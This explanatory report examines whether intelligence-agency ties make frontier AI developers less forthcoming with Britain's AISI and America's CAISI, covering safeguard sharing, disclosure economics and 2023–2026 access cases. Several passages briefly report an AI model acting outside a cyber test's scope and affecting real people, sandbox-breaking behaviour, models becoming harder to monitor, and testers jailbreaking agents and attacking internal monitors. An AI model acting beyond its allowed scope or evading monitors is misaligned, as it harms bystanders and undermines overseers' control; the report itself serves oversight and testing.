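# Whether intelligence ties make frontier AI developers less candid with government AI institutes

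## What developers share with AI institutes and why intelligence ties might matter

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise the state on their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither institute trains the most capable general-purpose models, so both depend on the companies that do. These companies, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

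Both institutes also work with intelligence agencies. AISI has links to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) takes part in model testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. An intelligence tie is any link through which an institute shares staff, tests, findings or direction with such an agency. A developer that expects its information to reach an intelligence agency this way may tell the institute less, or it may tell the institute more because the agency can offer knowledge and protection in return.

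### What the institutes can receive

An institute can test a public model as any customer can, but it needs the developer's consent for pre-deployment access, which lets it test a model before release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these versions because they learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen when it refuses to discuss the subject.

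Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and shared details of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both institutes the architecture of its safeguards, documented vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports, specific prohibited requests, and direct access to the scores of its classifiers, the programs that judge whether an exchange is harmful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave AISI comparable material, including prototype safeguards, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so that testers could keep attacking. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that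 both companies provided non-public tools and safeguard details.

Internal test results, logs and incident reports are different because they record what the developer has already seen. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what such reporting could include: red-teaming results (from deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), near misses, evidence of deception or of cyber capabilities, and failures of a company's own safety procedures. The public record of actual sharing is thinner. Neither company's 2025 account mentions handing over incident reports or logs of real-world use, which a nervous developer would have most reason to withhold.

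Developers share nearly all of this voluntarily. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes information-sharing channels "on a voluntary basis" and states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report red-team results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the government later rescinded it. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before it goes to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* cites a clause that rules out reading the order as a mandatory licensing scheme. The European Union and California do require some disclosures, but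 AISI and CAISI do not enforce those requirements.

Developers choose how candid to be with an institute: how early they share what they know, how fully, and how much they volunteer. These can vary independently. CAISI used early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to study the system's architecture, but attacked the product itself only after release. Volunteering is the hardest part to observe, because an institute cannot request a finding it doesn't know exists.

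### Three feared costs

Developers' most obvious fear is losing trade secrets. An institute may pass a developer's description of a safeguard's design to specialists at another agency who are helping with the test. Every office that holds a copy adds staff, computers and contractors from which the details can leak or a rival can steal them. Kolt and colleagues put this exposure first in their list of obstacles to reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), however, says companies can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided that the government can assure them of good information security. The disagreement is partly about whether the government can give that assurance.

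A different office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers most American export controls on commercial technology. Like CAISI, it is part of the Commerce Department. Suppose a developer reports that its new model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. CAISI asks an intelligence agency for a second opinion, the agency's analysts judge the capability dangerous in foreign hands, and their superiors take the matter to the bureau. The bureau can then send an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The restriction can also affect the developer's own staff, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), and AI developers employ many foreign engineers. But a finding could also reach the bureau directly from CAISI, without an intelligence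 agency being involved. Kolt and colleagues named the bureau in 2024 as one possible recipient of safety information.

One indiscreet official is enough to damage a developer's reputation. If a developer reports a near miss and the institute passes the report on, more people learn of it, and one of them may describe it to a journalist or a legislator. Customers then hear about it in words that the company did not choose. The intelligence tie itself can also hurt the developer, because foreign customers may look elsewhere if they come to regard the company as a source for American or British intelligence.

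The middle step in each path is onward sharing, in which an institute passes a developer's information to another agency or government. This is an ordinary part of the institutes' work. AISI, for example, promised in its founding paper to share findings, where appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies and international partners. An intelligence tie makes it more likely that the information will reach an intelligence agency, which has its own purposes and works in secret, so the developer may never learn what happened to it.

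### What a tie can offer in return

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that companies do not. A developer that reports a suspicious intrusion might learn who was behind it or which other firms the same group has targeted. Developers already have some official channels of this sort. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities that AI systems find (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

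Classified expertise also matters for testing. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". Anthropic also praised the institutes' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The institutes' tests have led developers to fix weaknesses. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI's testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. One universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards on almost any request, led Anthropic to restructure its defences.

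These are the companies' own accounts, and neither credits a particular discovery to an intelligence agency. Secret knowledge can also come from elsewhere in government. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company has already used the classifier on conversations with Claude. Because the agency is not an intelligence service, the case is better evidence for the value of classified expertise than for the value of an intelligence tie.

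Secure handling also makes intelligence ties attractive to developers. Agencies used to guarding secrets have vetted staff and isolated networks, and CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. The June 2026 order also makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). An intelligence tie can therefore improve the protection of a developer's secrets even as it lets more people see them.

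The desire for official goodwill is harder to document as a motive for sharing. A record of openness may help developers get what they want from governments. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI calls for a single national safety regime with federal testing through a stronger CAISI. That gives it a reason to keep federal officials content, but the proposal doesn't show that OpenAI shares more for that reason.

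### The choice as an inequality

A developer weighing one piece of information should disclose it if

B > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + p₃H₃

where B is the expected benefit, H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the sizes of the three harms (lost trade secrets, export controls, damaged reputation), and each p is the probability that disclosure brings about the harm beside it. Strictly, each p is the *added* probability. If a finding is bound to come out anyway, telling the institute costs little.

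An intelligence tie can affect both sides. The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars, for two imaginary findings. In both, the harms would cost 100 for trade secrets, 200 for export controls and 50 for reputation. The middle columns show the cost of each harm multiplied by its probability.

| Finding | Tie? | Benefit | Trade secrets | Export controls | Reputation | Total expected harm | Choice |
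|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hacking ability in a model | No | 10 | 100 × 2% = 2 | 200 × 1% = 2 | 50 × 4% = 2 | 6 | Disclose |
| New hacking ability in a model | Yes | 12 | 100 × 3% = 3 | 200 × 4% = 8 | 50 × 6% = 3 | 14 | Withhold |
| Suspected theft by foreign hackers | No | 4 | 100 × 3% = 3 | 200 × 0.5% = 1 | 50 × 4% = 2 | 6 | Withhold |
| Suspected theft by foreign hackers | Yes | 15 | 100 × 2% = 2 | 200 × 1% = 2 | 50 × 6% = 3 | 7 | Disclose |

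The developer does not report the hacking ability, because the tie would bring only slightly better advice and a much greater chance of export controls. The tie does make the suspected theft worth reporting, since an intelligence agency may be able to identify the thieves, while the institute alone can do little.

The first result depends on the developer's guess about the chance of export controls. With the tie in place and the other figures unchanged, the developer discloses if it puts that chance below 3 per cent and withholds if it puts it above. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a point or two, and rumour or one alarming precedent can shift the developer's estimate even if the institute has never passed anything on. The example also suggests that a tie may change the mix of what developers share more than the amount, with more about foreign attackers and less about what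 their own models can do. A developer can also send a summary without the logs, or wait until after release, so the timing and depth of disclosure need monitoring as well as outright silence.

### When silence gives a secret away

An old result in economics gives some reason to doubt that developers would keep withholding information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate 1981 papers, that silence can be read as bad news. Suppose each developer has one safety result, scored from 0 (alarming) to 100 (reassuring), with all scores equally likely. Developers can prove their scores at no cost and may say nothing, but they cannot lie. If all stayed silent, an institute would assume the average score, 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by revealing it. Once those developers had done so, the silent ones would average 25, and everyone above 25 would have a reason to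 reveal their scores. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst result remains hidden, and the institute can then infer that result from the developer's silence.

Unravelling depends on the institute knowing that there is a result to reveal. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in a 1985 paper on corporate disclosure. If only half of the developers have run the test, and the institute cannot tell which half, a silent developer might be hiding a bad result or might have no result to reveal. On the same scale of 0 to 100, unravelling then stops at a score of about 41. Developers with better results reveal them, while those with worse results, including the most alarming ones, stay quiet and look the same as companies that never ran the test.

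Frontier developers are in both situations. An institute knows that a leading company tests new models for cyber capabilities before release, and can draw conclusions if it doesn't receive the results. It doesn't know to expect a report of an engineer's chance discovery or a strange episode in the logs of a model in training. Even when the institute knows a result exists, unravelling weakens if disclosure itself carries risks for the developer, because silence may then mean only that the developer fears an export order. Unravelling also requires a recipient whose opinion matters to the developer, and an institute with no power over releases has limited means of penalising silence.

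### Why the evidence is thin

The public learns that a developer withheld information only if someone leaks it, a court or an investigator extracts it, or the developer reveals it later. The known cases may therefore not be typical. Even the terms of sharing can be secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework under the June order, but it had not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

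Low candour also has causes that would exist without intelligence agencies. One is release deadlines. The requested period of early access fell from 90 days in earlier drafts of the June order to 30 in the final text, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order* suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in a fast-moving and highly competitive industry. Kolt and colleagues write that companies may also hold back for fear that rivals will not be equally open, or that a written report will come up in a lawsuit. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously at all.

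Two studies from 2025 come closest to measuring developers' willingness to share. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies whose promises to the Biden administration included sharing information about risks. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6 per cent, and discussed the rest with their co-authors to settle the scores.

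The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored on sharing non-public information with government (12.5 per cent), compared with 56.3 per cent for sharing with other companies. Both earned the point through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, though signing an agreement does not show that a company volunteers unfavourable findings. The researchers counted only public proof, so a company that scored zero may still have shared information, and they noted that some firms may lack the authority to reveal what they have told governments. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so Google and Microsoft would probably now score by the same standard. Those agreements expressly provide for classified testing.

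Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed what companies had promised, not whether they had kept those promises. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 per cent. A single criterion covered information sharing with both peers and government. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 per cent for firm commitments that specified what they would share and with whom. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework.) Amazon scored 75 per cent, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Seven of the 12 scored 25 or below, often because of wording such as "may" or "aim to".

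Such scores are weak evidence of conduct, as OpenAI's case shows. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest overall score, and it was one of only two companies to earn their point for sharing with governments. But Stelling and colleagues placed it near the bottom for written commitments on sharing. OpenAI itself reported in 2025 that it had worked closely with AISI for months on unreleased safeguards.

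Neither study can isolate the effect of intelligence ties. The researchers did not record which recipients had ties, how strong those ties were or whether the companies knew of them. They also did not follow the same company before and after a tie changed. Their scores cover public documents and do not measure how early a developer told an institute something or whether the institute had to ask. A company could therefore score high or low regardless of how much it tells CAISI in confidence.

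### What would count as evidence

Individual cases can do better, if each one answers four questions:

- Did the developer have the information, and when?
- Did it know of the intelligence tie, or expect onward sharing, when it decided what to tell the institute?
- Did it tell a recipient without such a tie sooner, or in more detail?
- Could a deadline, a competitor or a lawyer explain the same behaviour?

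The strongest evidence that intelligence ties reduce candour would be testimony or internal documents in which a developer says it withheld information because an institute might pass it on to intelligence agencies. The next strongest would be a pattern in which several developers narrowed an institute's access soon after its ties deepened or an export order arrived, but still promptly reported the same kind of finding to a body without such ties. Other explanations would then look weak. A single delay near a product launch would be very weak evidence.

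The hypothesis would be less likely if developers maintained or expanded their disclosures after learning of an intelligence tie, especially if they volunteered awkward findings. It would also be less likely if they took such findings directly to an intelligence agency, or were just as guarded with recipients that had no such tie. Public praise for a partnership is weaker evidence, because a company that was withholding information would also have good reason to praise the partnership.

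## Access to models at Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, set up an advisory board in September 2023 whose members included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute two months later, so the institute has had an intelligence tie from the start, and there is no earlier period without one to compare. But the tie grew closer and more visible after 2023, and journalists and AISI have recorded many of the times developers handed over models or held them back.

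### Staff, partners and private findings

AISI's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a May 2026 New York Times article. The interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community, according to AISI's *About* page. Hiring a former intelligence officer is a looser tie than an arrangement to pass on findings, but former officers know whom to call at their old agency, and a developer cannot tell how often they make such calls.

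The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their computers. The centre promises not to pass companies' incident reports to regulators without the companies' consent. AISI lists two joint projects on its blog. One, from September 2025, examined how far the software industry's methods for reporting vulnerabilities suit the safeguards on AI models. The other, from spring 2026, covered how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. Both led to published work on defence, and neither is evidence that a developer's confidential material reached GCHQ.

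The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, which the article did not name. Some of this secrecy protects developers. A working method of extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot is dangerous until the company has fixed the weakness, so AISI's testers report their results to the company. But AISI also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, so a developer can expect officials outside the institute to read some findings about its model.

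The name change in February 2025 made the security focus official. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work more closely with the national security community and run a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The testing probably changed less than the announcement implied, since AISI's first technical results, in May 2024, had already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

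### Early promises and missed tests

Developers promised access before the institute opened. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies backed government testing of models before and after release. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment.

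Journalists soon found that the promises were largely unmet. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were pressing AISI to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI their latest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to having to satisfy a separate tester in every country and said the company's main relationship was with the American institute.

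Neither man mentioned intelligence agencies, but their silence is weak evidence because a company worried about GCHQ would be unlikely to tell a reporter so. The timing is more informative, since developers were most reluctant when the institute was new and had little to show them. It published its first technical results in May 2024, when it employed just over 30 technical researchers.

Access improved later in 2024. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and AISI shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement the two institutes had made in April. The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results in November and December. Within eight months, two of the three companies in Politico's report had given AISI access to unreleased models, knowing that the British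 and American institutes would share the results.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, about six weeks after the institute's change of name, and called the release experimental. It published a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had voluntarily made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies had agreed to be open about how they assess risks and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play.

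Google answered that it was honouring the commitments and that AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. According to Time magazine, which reported the letter, AISI received the model only after its public release.

The order of events fits the idea that closer intelligence ties made a developer more guarded, but little else about the case does. The parliamentarians mainly complained that Google had told the public too little too late, and intelligence agencies would have learned only what everyone else could read in a model card. Google was also competing hard with OpenAI, and calling a model "experimental" allowed it to release the model before finishing the paperwork for a full launch. Google DeepMind later expanded its collaboration with AISI, whose director had come from GCHQ, through a research agreement signed in December 2025.

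### Access grew while the ties deepened

The agreement with Google DeepMind was one of several. The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, and another with OpenAI in July that promised more sharing of technical information with AISI. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and the resilience of society. These documents record intentions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could oblige a company to share its models.

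Developers' conduct is better evidence than the agreements they signed, and the material they shared became more sensitive over time. By September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied the non-public tools and safeguard details described earlier, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) called this depth of access necessary for the work. In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. In July 2026 it described attacks its staff had made on the internal monitors that frontier companies use to catch misbehaving AI agents.

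| Period | Intelligence ties | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to 2024 | GCHQ's director on the predecessor's advisory board | Missed pre-release tests at first, then joint tests with the American institute |
| 2025 | New name and security focus; published work with the National Cyber Security Centre; a former GCHQ officer as interim director | Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release; safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI; a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 |
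| January to August 2026 | The same interim director until at least May; further work with the centre | Claude Mythos Preview; the Microsoft agreement; internal monitors of frontier companies |

AISI's access to models grew from 2025 onwards, whereas it should have shrunk if intelligence ties deterred developers. The ties may not have caused the growth, because much else changed in the same years. AISI's technical staff more than tripled, and its budget reached £66 million a year. Its chief technology officer and chief scientist had both worked at OpenAI, so developers were often dealing with people whose judgement they knew. The models also became much better at hacking, which gave companies a stronger reason to have a skilled outsider examine them before criminals did. GCHQ's expertise may also have attracted developers, but none has said how much it mattered.

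Access is only one part of candour, however. A company could give AISI access to a model but not disclose an unusual event in its training, and AISI's list of published tests would look the same.

### What AISI still does not get

The largest known gap in AISI's access is information about how developers build their models. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created, but AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both statements can be true if AISI means that companies tell it about their safety practices and release plans but not their training methods. If it means more than that, one of the statements is wrong or out of date.

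A tester without this information has to infer it from the model's responses. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, its developer may have removed the relevant material from the training data, or may only have trained the model to decline. In the second case, an attacker who gets past the refusal could obtain the knowledge. AISI can use thousands of prompts to look for the difference, but the developer could simply explain what it did.

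Trade secrecy is enough to explain why companies keep their training methods to themselves. These methods are among the most valuable things a frontier developer owns, and a rival could copy many of them from a written description, so a company would have good reason to withhold them even from an institute with no link to GCHQ. Withholding them from the AI Security Institute would be evidence that intelligence ties make developers less candid only if the same developers had disclosed them to a comparable body without such ties.

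### Why onward sharing abroad can cost an institute its access

An institute that relies on developers' goodwill also has to be careful about which other governments it shares information with. By 2026, about ten other countries had followed Britain's example and set up similar bodies, many of which belong to an international network. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should pass to that network. Sharing can build trust, avoid duplicated work and bring countries closer to agreement on standards. But companies have strong commercial reasons to protect what they know, and may stop confiding in an institute that shares it too widely.

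Thurnherr's procedure applies to information that would be useful to share. The institute considers whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or increase risks to national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is clearly yes, it keeps the information from the network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. It judges uncertain cases individually. She sorted examples into three tiers.

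| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network |
| "Gray area" | Results of pre-release tests passed on after release, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | The same results passed on before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at developers, model weights | Keep from the network; perhaps share with one ally |

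A test result can move from one tier to another solely because of timing. Before a model's release, a competitor can use the result to learn what a rival's next product will do, or a foreign government can use it to learn which line of research has succeeded. After release, the result is much less useful to them because anyone can test the model.

The risk of a leak also rises with the number of institutes that hold a document. Suppose that each institute independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a given document in a year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 per cent with one holder and 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 per cent, with ten. A developer that accepted the first risk may not accept the second, and it usually cannot check how well the other nine guard their files. It can respond by sending AISI less next time. Thurnherr notes that this would do most damage where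 an institute cannot compel disclosure or does not know what to ask for.

Thurnherr reasoned from incentives and did not survey developers, so the proposal explains how onward sharing could reduce candour, but not whether it has. By the same reasoning, an intelligence agency is one more recipient, though probably a more secure one than most institutes. AISI does shield companies by hiding their names. It used code names for the models in its first technical results, and it was still withholding a developer's identity in December 2026.

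Thurnherr also assumed that the British and American institutes would decide what to share, but in September 2026 the White House intervened before AISI had received the models.

### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. Eight days later, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the American government to admit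 more partners in the US and abroad. A British government spokesperson said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

OpenAI, by contrast, probably gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra, which it released the same week, on September 3, and rated "critical" for cyber capabilities. Jones reports that AISI tested the model that week, and AISI usually tests models before launch.

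The explanation for Anthropic's decision became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates American cyber policy, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The senior administration official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request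 "because they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

Three more models may have been affected. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these models too, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

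On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US administration no longer objected to American developers giving AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also cites the Telegraph and credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. He lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

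Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been waiting for Mythos 5.1 since its launch on September 1, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. There is no published account of whether AISI ever received it.

### A developer's reluctance or a government's instruction

The two explanations predict different behaviour. A developer that distrusted AISI would choose to withhold access, probably without matching its rivals, and would continue regardless of what the US government said. If it were instead following an instruction, it would stop giving access when the US government asked and resume when the government relented.

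The Financial Times's account seems to support the view that Anthropic was reluctant, because it says that Anthropic declined, and it appeared two weeks before anyone reported a request. But no source says when the request was made. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, so the order would have come at or before the launch. Anthropic's announcement is also consistent with an instruction, since it said from the start that wider access depended on coordination with the government.

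One precedent came in June, when the same White House office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was deciding which companies could have early access to new models, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary. The June executive order had already given American agencies a voluntary route to see models first.

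Anthropic had particular reason not to treat a White House request as optional. In June the US government had used export controls to cut off foreign users' access to the company's two most advanced models. After that, sending a foreign government a still more capable model without Washington's approval would have been a serious risk. Even if the White House made its request only after September 1, Anthropic may have been acting on what it expected officials to want.

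An incident during AISI's testing could also have made Anthropic hesitate. On August 4 AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a cyber test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and was testing the model without its cyber safeguards. A developer might reasonably have wanted better containment before giving AISI access to a stronger model. But nobody has reported this as a reason, and on October 23 Anthropic published its review of the incident alongside AISI's investigation.

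Fear of GCHQ is the weakest of the possible explanations. None of the reports mentions it, and AISI's intelligence ties applied equally to both companies, yet in the same week AISI received OpenAI's most powerful model but not Anthropic's. GCHQ and the NSA, the two agencies such a fear would involve, have shared intelligence with each other since the 1940s. AISI's leadership had, if anything, become less tied to GCHQ, since by September de Zoete, a former Downing Street adviser, had replaced the former GCHQ officer.

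AISI's intelligence ties could also have affected the American government's decisions, rather than the developers'. The official wanted American systems secured before partners received models that might find flaws in those systems. That reasoning applies to any foreign tester, but more strongly to one that works with a foreign signals intelligence agency, even a friendly one. No official has said that AISI's ties were a consideration. If they were, they kept AISI from getting a model that Anthropic might have been willing to share.

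### The test of Mythos 5.2

AISI was testing Anthropic's unreleased models again before the end of the year. On December 2 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reported findings from pre-deployment testing. The models tested included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI also tested a newer model under the code name Derwent but did not say who made it.

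Neither account explains how or when AISI obtained Mythos 5.2. Most likely, Washington withdrew its request by October 11, Anthropic supplied the model in the following weeks, and AISI tested it before the launch, which Help Net Security reported in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Anthropic may have sent an early version before October, or American agencies may have had to finish their own review first.

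Whichever of these timings is right, Anthropic again gave AISI access to a version that most customers would never see. A company that had stayed away in September because of AISI's links to GCHQ would have had the same reason to stay away from this test, since AISI was still working with the security agencies. The return of access therefore suggests that the government's request was the main cause of the September gap, although the evidence comes from only one company.

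Legislation could give AISI the power, which it now lacks, to demand models, but it would not remove the problem that became clear in September. A British law might require Anthropic to submit a model before offering it in Britain, while the White House told the company to wait. Anthropic could satisfy both governments only by delaying the British release until the American review was over, and AISI would still test the model second.

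## American testing from CAISI's agreements to the NSA's classified review

The White House wanted American agencies to examine new models before AISI did, and by September 2026 it had two ways to do this. In the older one, a developer gives its model to CAISI, which invites specialists from other agencies, including the NSA, to help test it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second, in which the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models need special handling. Intelligence staff may see a developer's material either way, but the NSA, which used to advise a civilian institute, now makes the central decision itself.

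### A civilian institute that invites the NSA

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

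The NSA became involved three months later, as a founding member of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other founders included the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chairs the taskforce. Members lend it experts and equipment, and they jointly design tests and attack models to find weaknesses. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

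An NSA analyst can encounter a developer's model, possibly with few or no safeguards, by taking part in a test or by commenting on one through the taskforce. NIST's announcements describe both routes but not what the analyst may take back to the NSA, which would matter most to a developer worried about information being passed on.

CAISI has since renegotiated the two original agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST presented CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

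### What the signatures show

OpenAI and Anthropic first signed before the taskforce existed, so their decisions could not have been a judgment on it. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, the NSA's membership of the taskforce had been public for almost 18 months, and the new agreements provided for classified testing and for evaluators from across government. All three evidently decided that this was no reason to refuse.

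The two earlier signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, are a better test because they dealt with the institute both before and after the NSA joined its taskforce. Both stayed under renegotiated terms, and by September 2025, ten months after the taskforce began, Anthropic had given CAISI the architecture of its safeguards and internal reports on them, and OpenAI had given it early access to ChatGPT Agent. A company alarmed by the NSA's presence would more likely have shared only the minimum.

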